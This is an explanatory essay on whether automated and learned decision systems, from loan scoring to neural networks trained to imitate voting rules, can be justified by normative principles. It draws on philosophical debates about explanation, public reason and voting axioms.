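# Can learned decision systems justify their outcomes by normative principles?

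## Explaining a decision and justifying it

A learned decision system is software that turns cases or preferences into outcomes using a formula that its developers fitted to data rather than wrote as a rule. Banks use such systems to estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan, hospitals use them to help decide which patients to treat first, and some police forces use them to choose where to patrol. The output is often formally a recommendation, which an official can follow or ignore. Researchers have also trained neural networks, the layered numerical models behind most current artificial intelligence, to pick a winner from a group's ballots.

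People affected by a decision may want to know why it came out as it did. That question covers several requests, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

### Three answers to a refused applicant

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that uses a model fitted to past borrowers' records to estimate each applicant's probability of default. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate, or score, exceeds a threshold. One applicant earns 900 euros a month, has a stable job and has defaulted twice in recent years. The average score in the data is 0.4. The applicant's low income adds 0.2, the defaults add 0.3 and the stable job subtracts 0.1, so the applicant's score is 0.8 and the bank refuses the loan.

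This breakdown, the kind that feature-attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME produce, is an explanation, meaning an account of how a decision came about or what caused it. Even if it is entirely correct, the applicant can still ask why two defaults should weigh so heavily, or why the threshold is set where it is.

The bank might answer by citing the model's accuracy. It could run the model on old files and report that the results match what the files record in, say, 95 of 100 cases. If the files record whether borrowers repaid, high accuracy is evidence about something a lender has good reason to care about. But when they record loan officers' decisions instead, it shows only that the model reproduces those decisions, including the effects of the officers' prejudices. Even accurate predictions of repayment do not settle how much risk is too much, or whether a bank may consider an applicant's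 age.

A justification is an account of why a decision is right or acceptable by a stated standard. In the justification that Tajouri and colleagues sketch, the bank cites a credit policy meant to keep applicants out of debt they cannot afford. It also says that it sets the income threshold from statistical models and regulatory guidelines, and that applicants close to the threshold can get another product or a new review. This gives the applicant a standard they can dispute, along with the bank's other claims.

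Researchers disagree about what makes a justification succeed. Hénin and Le Métayer, whose work Tajouri and colleagues discuss, tie justification to an external reference such as a legal or ethical norm. Tajouri and colleagues think a justification does not need one. They ask instead whether the recipient could come to accept the decision through an exchange of arguments. The first test is weak because the person a norm disadvantages may not accept it, and the second because people accept bad arguments and reject good ones. Stating the standard openly at least separates the question of whether the decision meets it from the question of whether anyone should accept it.

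### Motivating and normative reasons

Philosophers draw a related distinction between normative and motivating reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not it moved the decision-maker. A motivating reason is the consideration that did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it and may also be what moved the minister. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will profit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity would support the tax just as strongly, but her own reason for introducing it would not support it.

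Motivating and normative reasons can each occur without the other. In an example of Parfit's, someone jumps into a canal because of a mistaken belief, and so has a motivating reason to jump but no normative one. If the canal was frozen and the jumper failed to notice, there was also a normative reason against jumping that did not motivate the jumper.

The encyclopedia entry also distinguishes explanatory reasons. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he sees it, she has been unfaithful. She has not, so the fact that he believed it explains the killing. The breakdown of the loan score gives explanatory reasons of this kind. It is doubtful that a fitted formula has motivating reasons in the full sense, since it does not weigh considerations as a minister does. But one can still ask which inputs affected the result and compare them with the reasons that someone gives afterwards.

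A reason that would justify a decision may not be the reason it was made. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company whose software rejects every job applicant from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires nearby to support the local economy. That may well be a normative reason for hiring locally, but the company may have had another motive, such as keeping out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. Stated reasons are faithful when they match what produced the decision, but a faithful reason can still be a bad one.

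Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, note that an agent that learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward can offer no real justification for what it does beyond the uninformative "it maximized the reward". That may be a true explanation of the action, but it gives a normative reason for it only if somebody can show that the reward measures something worth having.

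They also describe two separate tasks in normative explanation. One can explain why an action is right overall by citing the considerations for and against it, but explaining why a consideration counts at all requires a more substantive theory. Two loan officers may agree that the defaults made refusal right, one because unpayable debt harms borrowers and the other because the bank has a duty to its depositors. They will disagree about an applicant whose family has offered to cover any loss.

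### The outcome, the rule and the decision to use the system

Knoks and Slavkovik note that actions, policies and norms can all need justification. With a decision system, it helps to separate the single outcome, the rule that assigns outcomes to all cases, and the institution's decision to use the system. An argument for one of these may not support the others.

A legal justification for a system may not explain its individual decisions, as in French university admissions, which Tajouri and colleagues studied. Until 2018 the state used a platform called APB, under which lotteries often decided between equally good candidates in crowded subjects such as law and medicine. France's highest administrative court pointed out in December 2017 that the lotteries had no basis in law. The replacement, Parcoursup, rests on a statute and on the Gale-Shapley algorithm, a well-understood method for matching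 applicants to places. Those are respectable grounds for adopting the platform, but they do not justify the criteria for ranking applicants, which universities and even single departments set themselves. Some rank applicants by hand and others use local algorithms. Rejected candidates mostly receive standardised replies, and they lodge about 23,000 appeals a year with the regional authorities. According to Tajouri and colleagues, they mainly want to know why a good school record did not earn them a place, which the legal argument for the platform does not explain.

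The matching step in Parcoursup is a written procedure, so its defenders can argue for it line by line. This isn't possible with a learned system, whose rule consists of thousands or millions of fitted numbers. Anyone who wants to justify such a rule has to name properties that a good rule should have and show that this one has them. Such properties are hard to define for most kinds of decision, but for voting, social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has exact statements of them.

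### Seven ballots and two winners

A preference profile is the list of all voters' rankings of the alternatives. A voting rule is a function that assigns a non-empty set of winners to every preference profile, with more than one winner when alternatives tie. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2025) singles out three standard rules. Under Plurality, the alternative with the most first places wins. Under Borda, with three alternatives, each voter gives 2 points to the top one, 1 to the middle one and 0 to the last, and the highest total wins. Under Copeland, the alternative that beats the most others in head-to-head majority contests wins.

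Suppose three voters rank a over b over c, two rank b over c over a, and two rank c over b over a.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places (Plurality) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Borda points | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Head-to-head contests won (Copeland) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Plurality elects a. Borda and Copeland elect b, which beats a by four votes to three and c by five to two. None of these results comes from a miscount. A network that imitated Plurality perfectly would return a, and one that imitated Borda perfectly would return b. Each would be 100 percent accurate against its own records.

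The choice therefore needs a reason beyond the vote count. In favour of a, more voters rank it first than any other alternative, and Plurality asks voters for only one name. But four of the seven voters rank a last, and it loses to each rival head to head. Jean-Charles de Borda pointed out this defect of Plurality in 1784, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* recounts.

Borda and Copeland agree here, but they can disagree. The same entry gives 21 ballots over four candidates on which C beats every other candidate head to head, including B by 11 to 10, yet B has more Borda points than C, 44 to 38. B leads on points because Borda counts the size of each win, and B beat the weakest candidate by 21 to 0. Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed in the eighteenth century about which candidate such ballots favour, and theorists still disagree.

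### Eight axioms

In voting theory, an axiom is a normative principle for voting rules, stated precisely enough to check. *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving* (Boixel and Endriss, 2020) uses seven of the eight axioms in the table below. Independence is stated in the form that Hornischer and Terzopoulou use. In the table, "abc" means a ballot that ranks a first, b second and c last, and "the seven ballots" are those above.

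| Axiom | Requirement | Small instance |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Reordering the voters leaves the winners unchanged. | If an abc voter and a cba voter exchange ballots, the result stays the same. |
| Neutrality | Exchanging alternatives on all ballots exchanges them in the result. | If b wins on the seven ballots, a wins once a and b trade places on each of them. |
| Pareto | If all voters rank x above y, y does not win. | On the ballots abc and bac, c does not win. |
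| Condorcet | An alternative that beats every other by a majority is the only winner. | On the seven ballots, b alone wins. |
| Independence | If x wins and y loses, y still does not win on any ballots where each voter keeps x and y in the same order. | If a wins and b loses on the seven ballots, b must not win after the two cba voters switch to bca. |
| Reinforcement | If two separate groups have winners in common, exactly those win when the groups vote together. | One committee has a and b tied, another elects b; together they elect b alone. |
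| Cancellation | If every head-to-head contest is a tie, all alternatives win. | On the ballots abc and cba, all three win. |
| Faithfulness | With a single voter, that voter's top alternative is the only winner. | On the ballot abc, a wins. |

The last of these has nothing to do with faithful reasons in the earlier sense.

All three rules satisfy Anonymity, Neutrality and Pareto. Plurality fails Condorcet on the seven ballots. It also fails Independence in the instance in the table, because b has four first places and wins once the two voters switch, although nobody has changed their mind between a and b. It fails Cancellation because b has no first places on the ballots abc and cba. Borda fails Condorcet on the 21 ballots, and it also fails Independence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on voting, A leads with 15 points to B's 14 and C's 13. Some voters then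 move a fourth candidate up from last place, and the totals become 11, 12 and 13. The order of A, B and C reverses, though every voter still ranks the three as before.

Copeland satisfies Condorcet but violates Reinforcement. The two axioms conflict, as Boixel and Endriss note, and an example with nine voters shows how. Suppose a committee of six casts the ballots *acb*, *cba* and *bac* twice each. The three alternatives are in symmetric positions, so by Anonymity and Neutrality all of them win. A second committee of three votes *abc*, *abc* and *bac*, so *a* beats both rivals and wins alone by Condorcet. Since *a* is the only alternative that wins in both committees, Reinforcement requires it to win the joint election. But on the nine ballots together, *b* beats both *a* and *c* by five to four, so Condorcet requires *b* to win. Copeland therefore elects *b*, while Borda, which satisfies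 Reinforcement, elects *a*.

Axioms can also determine the outcome of a single election without a voting rule. Boixel and Endriss give the example of two voters with the ballots abc and bac. Pareto excludes c. Swapping a and b turns each voter's ballot into the other's, so by Anonymity and Neutrality either both a and b win or neither does. Since at least one alternative must win, both do.

These axioms concern how a rule treats voters and ballots. Philosophers also use an epistemic standard, which is how well a rule finds an answer that is correct independently of the vote. The classic result is Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if one of two options is correct, and voters judge independently and are each right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority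 is right about 65 percent of the time. Under an epistemic standard, accuracy can be a substantial part of a justification if the records contain the correct answers. Records of elections over preferences usually contain only the winners that some earlier rule picked.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that conflict between such principles is not peculiar to a few rules. His theorem concerns procedures that turn individual rankings into one social ranking, possibly with ties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), no such procedure for more than two alternatives meets all of these conditions:

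- It works for every possible list of individual rankings (Unrestricted Domain).
- It always yields a ranking, never a cycle (Social Ordering).
- It places x above y whenever every individual does (Weak Pareto).
- There is no individual whose strict preferences always prevail (Nondictatorship).
- The social order of x and y depends only on how individuals order those two (Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives).

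Comparing alternatives in pairs and following the majority, the natural candidate, does not always produce a winner. With the three ballots abc, bca and cab, majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. These preferences form a cycle, so every alternative loses to another.

The same ballots also cause a problem for rules that only name winners. Suppose a wins, although two of the three voters prefer c to a. If b is moved to the bottom of every ballot, c beats both a and b, so by Condorcet c wins and a loses. No voter has changed the order of a and c, so by Independence a cannot win on the original ballots either. Parallel arguments exclude b and c. Therefore, no voting rule, written or learned, can satisfy both Condorcet and Independence on every profile with three voters and three alternatives.

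Arrow's theorem does not apply to a choice between two alternatives, where majority rule does well by most standards, and it does not show that every outcome is arbitrary. Arrow called his conditions "value judgments", so one may reject them. Independence is the most criticized. Gerry Mackie objects that it would make the ranking of Gore against Bush in the 2000 American election ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, even though he was on the ballot and relevant to the choice. Its defenders reply that rules without it give voters a reason to misreport their preferences, for instance by ranking a strong rival last under Borda. Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to collect more than rankings, such as grades.

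One can also give up Unrestricted Domain when voters' preferences have a known structure. Suppose that a, b and c in the seven ballots are low, medium and high spending on a park. Each voter then has a favourite level and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and such preferences, majority comparison never produces a cycle, and the median voter's favourite wins. When the seven voters are ordered by favourite level, the fourth is the median and wants medium spending, so b wins.

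## Arguments for and against requiring normative reasons

The axioms show that exact reasons for a collective decision can exist, but not whether the people who use a learned decision system owe anyone such reasons. Philosophers who think users do owe reasons disagree about who can demand them, and about whether good reasons are enough when nobody knows how the system reached its result.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

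In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) treats one party as accountable to another if it has to justify its conduct and may face a sanction when the other finds the justification inadequate. A bank that refuses a loan might cite the past successes of its machine learning methods, the science behind a psychometric test or even divine providence. An applicant who is sceptical about machine learning, science or God will reject the corresponding justification. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards settle the dispute, but if the applicant's standards settle it, anyone with unusual views can block even the most careful system.

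Binns looks for a way out in public reason, an idea with roots in Rousseau and Kant that John Rawls and others revived. It requires that rules binding everyone be justifiable by principles that all reasonable people share. Applied to decision systems, the argument runs as follows:

1. People who exercise power over others owe them a justification.
2. A justification that rests on beliefs its recipients could reasonably reject leaves them subject to someone else's will.
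3. Anyone who deploys a decision system relies on contestable assumptions about what its predictions are worth and what is fair.
4. They must therefore be able to defend those assumptions by standards that all reasonable people could accept.

The third premise is hard to deny. Even a bank that has never discussed fairness has taken a position on whether it may judge one applicant by how other people with similar records behaved. Binns accepts that the first premise has limits. Few people object when a dating service matches people by gender and sexuality, and governments may have to meet stricter standards than companies.

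The conclusion restricts complaints as well as decisions. Suppose landlords used to favour members of one religion, and a rental agency removes that bias from the data behind its scoring system. A member who now finds it harder to rent a flat has no valid complaint, because not everyone could accept religion as a reason for favouring a tenant.

The argument does not list the shared principles. Binns expects citizens to work them out through debate and notes that philosophers disagree about how. The clearest candidates, such as equal liberty and equality of opportunity, rule out religious favouritism but do not settle at what risk of default a bank should refuse a loan. Public reason can therefore exclude some justifications and still permit several incompatible decisions.

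### A right to know the criteria and the case for them

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model for rating schoolteachers, and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The teachers could find no one to explain the ratings. Sarah Bax, who taught mathematics, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that individuals have a moral right to an explanation, whether or not the law grants one. On her account, a right must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to influence the rules one lives under, plan around them and challenge mistakes. It is weighty in institutions that people cannot avoid and in which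 others hold authority over them. Opaque systems threaten this interest, so people have a right to explanations if these are necessary to protect it and the burden of providing them is tolerable.

Vredenburgh uses "explanation" broadly enough to include justification. Someone who wants to qualify for a loan next year needs a causal explanation, which describes what people generally have to do to meet the bank's rules. To dispute a rule, a person needs a justification, which she calls a normative explanation. It gives the rule and the main reasons in its favour.

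She begins her case for defending the criteria, not just disclosing them, with the example of Kyle Behm. In 2012 and 2013 he applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. One could conclude that evidence of wrongdoing is enough and nobody needs the employer's reasons.

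Vredenburgh replies that most applicants do not have a father who is a lawyer. In her example, a job applicant learns that she was rejected because of her credit score. The applicant is unlikely to know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor sign. She cannot tell what to challenge until she knows why the employer uses the score.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, dispute that explanations are necessary. They argue that a right to them is usually superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what its defenders want. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but argue that such cases are too rare to support a right. Behm's case gives them some support, since an audit comparing rejection rates for people with and without his diagnosis might have exposed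 the problem. Such an audit would be less useful against the credit check if employers applied the same bad criterion to everybody. Employers would then need to defend the criterion itself, although they could publish one defence for all applicants.

To limit the burden of explanation, Vredenburgh asks only for a high-level description of the rules. She cites an Australian government system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading people's annual income evenly across the fortnights of the year. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars while working for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would average this to 1,000 dollars a fortnight for the whole year, so the person would seem to have had an income while on benefits. Anyone who knows the averaging rule can see the mistake without knowing why officials adopted it.

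A neural network has no written rule to disclose. Vredenburgh suggests that experts build a simpler model with explicit rules and check whether its outputs match the network's on new cases. The right to explanation she defends then depends on how well a simple model can approximate a complicated one.

### Power that the public can inspect

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, thinks that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person a decision affects. One of his examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use when deciding whom to detain before trial. The head of the company behind it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt one definition of fairness over another. Previously, no individual could have done that without going through legislatures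 or courts.

His argument has three premises:

1. Power over others is permissible, with rare exceptions, only if its holders follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it.
2. Procedures and authority meet this condition only if the community can check them.
3. The community cannot check them if the decision system is secret or nobody can understand it.
4. Those who use such systems must therefore be able to explain them well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to check.

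The second premise needs the most support. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by secret random draw, tells only the people chosen and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a resident to pick up some litter. The resident has no way to check that the constable was appointed, and Lazar concludes that the town has not given the constables any authority. One could object that the constable has authority but cannot prove it. Even then, the town would have reason enough to keep records, because residents cannot tell a constable from an impostor and the town cannot discipline or dismiss people it cannot identify.

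On this view, the public mostly needs information about procedure. Lazar includes the rules a system applies, the data behind it, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a tiny change in the input would reverse the result, and who made the choices that shaped it. Elected representatives can sometimes receive this information in confidence, as with military systems. A government could therefore satisfy the duty without giving a rejected applicant an answer about her own case, which Vredenburgh's right would not allow.

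Lazar also denies that a justification alone is enough. Citizens would have good reason to overthrow even a wise dictator who had excellent reasons for every decree. The public may also most need to know how a decision was made when it has no justification.

### What LIME and SHAP calculate

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reverse these priorities. They hold that people affected by automated decisions have a claim to a justification, not to an explanation. As part of their case, they criticize the tools developers use to explain complex models, which Babic and Cohen (2023) had earlier called "fool's gold". These tools are post hoc, meaning they produce an account of an output afterwards, without revealing the model's internal structure.

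LIME explains a bank's refusal of an applicant called Steve by running the bank's model on many slight variations of his file and fitting a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients serve as the explanation. Another applicant, Stacey, would get different coefficients from the same model, because a straight line can match a curve closely at one point but not everywhere.

Suppose, for example, that a model's score is the square of a single input, and Steve's input is 1. The line that best matches the curve there is 2 times the input minus 1. This line is close to the model at an input of 1.1, where it gives 1.2 and the model gives 1.21, but not at Stacey's input of 3, where it gives 5 and the model gives 9. A line fitted to Stacey's case would have a coefficient of 6 instead of 2.

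SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint cost or gain. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with two people who share a taxi. If Alice books first, the ride costs 10 dollars and adding Bob costs another 10. If Bob books first, the ride costs 15 dollars and adding Alice costs another 5. Each person pays the average of what they add in the two orders, so Alice pays 7.50 dollars and Bob pays 12.50. SHAP treats a model's inputs as the passengers and its output as the fare. The shares add up to the fare, but Alice doesn't add 7.50 dollars in either order. Similarly, a breakdown of a loan score can add up correctly without describing how the model combines income and past defaults.

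This shows that the numbers do not describe the model's actual workings, but they may still be useful. A line that fits well around Steve's file may correctly indicate that a slightly higher income would have helped him. However, *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman 2026) reviews studies in which people saw scores for the importance of each input or examples of changes that would alter the result. They mostly became no better at predicting what the model would do, and their own decisions improved little or not at all.

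### Justifying the output of a black box

Babic and colleagues do not object to models simple enough to read directly, but they doubt that such models can replace complex ones trained on images, text or medical records. For those they propose justification instead. Their argument can be put in four steps:

1. An effective explanation of a decision has to supply the motivating reasons behind it.
2. Post hoc tools cannot supply them for a complex model.
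3. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can give without knowing what moved the decision-maker.
4. People can therefore justify decisions that they cannot explain, and they can trust a model that is both justifiable and reliable.

They compare this with the work of an appeal court. An American federal appeals judge usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound. The appeals judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, but this normally has no legal bearing because the court reviews the reasons in the written opinion, not the psychology behind them.

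The main example is a patient called Tom, whom an automated system has placed low in the queue for a kidney. To justify his place, the hospital would discuss how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many years of good health he could expect compared with other patients. It might also hold that race must never count, whatever the consequences. The hospital could give these reasons without examining how the model works internally.

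Babic and colleagues then describe an extreme queue of 100 patients. The first 50 are White, in their fifties and in poor health, and the other 50 are Black, in their twenties and in good health. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. The outcome looks hard to justify, but they note that someone might defend it if a fair lottery had produced it. They leave open whether a justification should rest on the process, the outcome or both.

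The lottery defence works only if the decision was actually made by lottery. Here the queue itself is evidence against that, since a fair draw would put all the White patients first about once in 10<sup>29</sup> attempts. A less lopsided queue could come from a lottery or from a biased model, and only a record of the procedure would show which. Justifications that appeal to process therefore need some of the explanation that Lazar asks for.

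The first premise is also too strong. Babic and colleagues themselves write that machines generally have no readily discernible motives. If so, failing to report a model's motives does not by itself mean failing to explain its output. Developers can still say what data they used, what they trained the model to predict and where they set the threshold.

### Reasons that played no part in the decision

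A justification written after a decision may give reasons that had no influence on it. Babic and colleagues criticise LIME and SHAP for rationalising decisions in this way, but the criticism seems to apply to their own proposal too. They answer that a normative reason is not meant to report a motive, so it can be sound no matter when someone thinks of it. This is right for a single outcome, as the corrupt minister's drinks tax shows. But the hospital would have to word its answer carefully, because "Your place is defensible because others need a kidney more" could be true when "we placed you there because others need a kidney more" is false.

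The objection is stronger when we look beyond a single outcome. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines a chess player who picks a move because it makes the board look balanced. The move happens to be the best available, so there are good reasons for it, but nobody should take this player's advice on the next move. Likewise, a system might flag a person as dangerous because of race, and the person might in fact be dangerous. Even though the flag would be correct, a court should not rely on the system. Babic and colleagues also require reliability, which helps here if someone can measure it across enough different cases.

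After-the-fact reasons are also too easy to find when several principles are available. On the seven ballots discussed earlier, an official could defend a network's choice of *a* by citing its three first places, or a choice of *b* by citing its victories over both rivals. Such reasons constrain the official only if they must also be applied in the next election. Babic and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a hospital treats the sickest influenza patients first, notices a racial imbalance among those treated and switches to treating the poorest. The final totals may look balanced, but the hospital would at least have to disclose the switch and give its reason, which might itself need justifying.

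The comparison with an appeal court has a related weakness. Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, but treat this as an extreme exception. Appeal courts can ignore most motives partly because other rules keep judges with a stake in a case from hearing it. A model trained on prejudiced records needs a comparable check, which requires finding out what influences its outputs. Language models raise the same problem because they can write plausible reasons for almost any output.

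Defenders of black-box systems often reply that people are opaque too. Judges and doctors may not know their real motives, so it seems unfair to expect more of software. Lazar answers that institutions can explain their decisions without anyone examining private motives, by stating which procedure they followed, what evidence they used and who had the authority to decide. The opacity of human minds therefore weakens the demand for true motives but not the demand for records.

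It is also unclear whether people care only about normative reasons in ordinary life. Babic and colleagues mention a child who throws a rock at a window. The parent wants to know why the child thought this was acceptable, not how the child's arm moved. But that question is about what the child had in mind, so a good reason the child thought of an hour later would not answer it.

### When reliable results may be enough

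Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. According to Babic and colleagues, people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Understanding a system also does not guarantee trust in it. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple formula for allocating organs that is fair except that it lowers the chances of patients who drive red sports cars. Anyone who understood that formula would trust it less.

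Buijsman discusses several philosophers who conclude that reliability is what matters. Alex John London argues that preferring explainable systems to more accurate ones can harm patients whose diseases then go undetected. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that doctors may rely on a system if there is good evidence, including expert knowledge about whether its inputs are relevant, that it mostly gives trustworthy results. They would reject a program that infers criminality from faces even if it did well on a test. Maya Krishnan adds that one can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, without understanding the model.

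Lazar replies that the medical cases are special because researchers can test a treatment in controlled trials, and patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, whose interests largely match their own. Public decisions often have none of these features. A decision may even prevent anyone from checking its accuracy, as when a bank refuses a loan and never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

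The drug example also depends on agreement about the goal, since hardly anyone needs an argument that relieving pain is good. The seven ballots, however, have different winners under Plurality and Borda, and a network could reproduce either rule reliably. Reliability can make it unnecessary to explain the model, but choosing the target still requires a normative reason.

Robbins thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision and its potential for harm, whoever or whatever makes it. One of his examples is software that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93 percent of the time, against 73 percent for human operators, and it was about 30 seconds faster. If it misses a case, he argues, the caller is no worse off than without it, so it should be judged only by its accuracy. He admits in a footnote that operators might themselves stop listening for signs.

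Buijsman argues more generally that an accurate system improves decisions only if people use it well, which they often do not. In one experiment, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86 percent of the time. Their accuracy was 53.9 percent with the system and 55.5 percent without it, largely because they kept their own answer in 72 percent of disagreements with the system. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85 percent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 percent accurate one because they made less effort.

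These results undermine the assumption that better predictions mean better decisions. They give weaker support to the claim that explanations would help. Buijsman cites a few studies in which explanations designed for the task reduced excessive reliance, but standard explanations mostly did not. The results also provide little evidence about systems that decide without a human in between.

### Robbins's objection

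Suppose a lender's model gives true explanations for its decisions, and it refuses one applicant because of height and neighbourhood and another because of a high ratio of debt to savings. To reject the first explanation and accept the second, the lender must already know which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that the lender could then write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. He calls this a catch-22 because machine learning, he says, is useful only where nobody knows the criteria, and without known criteria the explanations cannot justify the decisions.

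Babic and colleagues reply that one can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to admit students on college grades and an entrance test alone, and still not know which combination picks out the most talented. The weights can change which applicant ranks first. Suppose one applicant has 90 points for grades and 70 for the test, and another has 70 and 85. With equal weights, the first leads 80 to 77.5. If the test counts twice as much as grades, the second leads 80 to about 76.7.

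This answers the claim that learning would be pointless, but it does not support using black boxes, because the school can publish the formula on a single line once it has fitted the two weights. Data alone also cannot determine which weights to use. The school could choose the weights that best predict first-year marks or those that best predict who will pass the bar examination, and it needs a reason for preferring one target.

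Robbins also demands more prior knowledge than a reviewer needs. Someone can recognise that height is irrelevant to a loan decision without a complete list of relevant considerations. He accepts that an explanation can suggest new considerations. If a diagnostic model relied on eye colour, researchers could test whether eye colour indicates the disease and, if so, add it to an ordinary program.

The objection is stronger in voting than in lending because theorists have already written down many of the acceptable principles. A group that cares most about the Condorcet axiom can use Copeland's rule. A learned rule would have to offer something no known rule does, such as a better compromise between conflicting axioms.

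### Keeping opaque systems out of the final decision

Buijsman and Babic et al. agree that current tools do not adequately explain complex models, and neither would ban such models from important decisions. Babic et al. would let a black box produce the decision if people can justify the result. Buijsman would instead give the model some other task, so that whoever makes the final decision can explain it without mentioning the model.

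He describes a health insurer whose software pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee assesses all other claims without the software's help, so a customer whose claim is rejected can always ask a person for the reasons. In a system for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the software suggests which tests would reduce uncertainty, and the doctor makes the diagnosis from the results.

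This arrangement deals with rationalisation better than a justification written afterwards. The insurer's employee can give reasons that actually went into the refusal, as far as people ever can, so the customer can challenge the reasoning as well as the standard. Tom could dispute the hospital's principles, but he would not learn from its justification that the model had used his postcode.

But separating the model from the decision takes work, and it suits some decisions better than others. The insurer can automate approvals because paying one customer's claim does not require refusing another's. In a kidney queue, moving one patient up moves another down, and the same is true of university places and elections. In those cases an institution can write the ranking rule itself, leave the ranking to people, or use a learned system and defend its rankings. Buijsman also concedes that if an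 opaque system leads to better results in practice, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it. The objections about autonomy and legitimacy would remain.

### Which principles count

Anyone who asks for normative reasons has to say which ones are acceptable, and in Tom's case the choice could change the outcome. Babic and colleagues find his place in the extreme queue hard to justify, but the White patients in their example are older and in worse health. Two principles with serious defenders could therefore lead to different queues. A hospital that gives kidneys to the sickest first could arrive at the extreme queue without considering race, while one that tries to gain the most years of healthy life would probably reverse it.

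Counting opinions may not settle moral disputes. Babic and colleagues criticise the Moral Machine, a project that collected people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare and drew moral conclusions from the most frequent ones. They point out that slavery was wrong however many people supported it. They also doubt that software should choose between principles, because the facts in a dataset cannot determine which principle to adopt. They prefer reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. Two groups could do this carefully and still reach different conclusions.

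Binns's shared principles narrow the choice, but they can still leave much disagreement, as the voting axioms show. On the nine ballots from the two committees, Condorcet requires *b* to win, while Reinforcement requires *a* to win. People can accept either axiom without holding a religious doctrine or a controversial theory of the good life, so public reason gives no obvious ground for excluding one of them.

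Lazar suggests that officials should perhaps act only on reasons that no one in the community could reasonably reject. He thinks it probably matters more that the reasons are on the public record, where people can object to them. If the hospital had to state whether it ranks patients by urgency or by expected years of life, Tom would at least know which principle to argue against.

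## What a network learns from past outcomes

A society that has always elected its committee by Plurality could train a neural network on records of its past elections. Even if the network then picks the winners that Plurality would pick, the arguments for Plurality support its choices only if it also has the properties that people value in Plurality, such as treating all candidates alike. Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested whether networks have such properties, whereas earlier researchers had mostly measured how often a network picks the right winner.

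### Earlier networks trained to copy voting rules

Burka, Puppe and colleagues (2020), in *Voting*, trained small networks on up to 3,000 random elections with 7, 9 or 11 voters and three to five alternatives. As the correct answer, they used the Plurality winner, the Borda winner or, where one existed, the Condorcet winner, which is the alternative that beats every other head to head. The table shows how often networks trained on 1,000 elections with seven voters and five alternatives chose a winner under each rule.

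| Source of the training answers | Agreement with Plurality | Agreement with Borda | Agreement with Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 60% | 70% | 67% |
| Borda | 70% | 88% | 82% |
| Condorcet winners | 71% | 87% | 84% |

Even the networks trained on Plurality agreed with Borda more often than with Plurality. With three alternatives, they agreed with Borda 96 percent of the time and with Plurality 86 percent of the time. Adding another layer to the networks barely changed the results.

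Burka and colleagues suggest that Borda's additive structure suits these networks, and that the ballots contain much information that Plurality ignores. Their encoding of the ballots probably mattered too. They recorded each ballot as a list of pairwise comparisons, using a 1 or a 0 to show which of two alternatives the voter prefers. An alternative's Borda points are the number of comparisons it wins, so a network can find them by addition. To recognise a first place, however, the network has to detect that one alternative wins all its comparisons on the same ballot.

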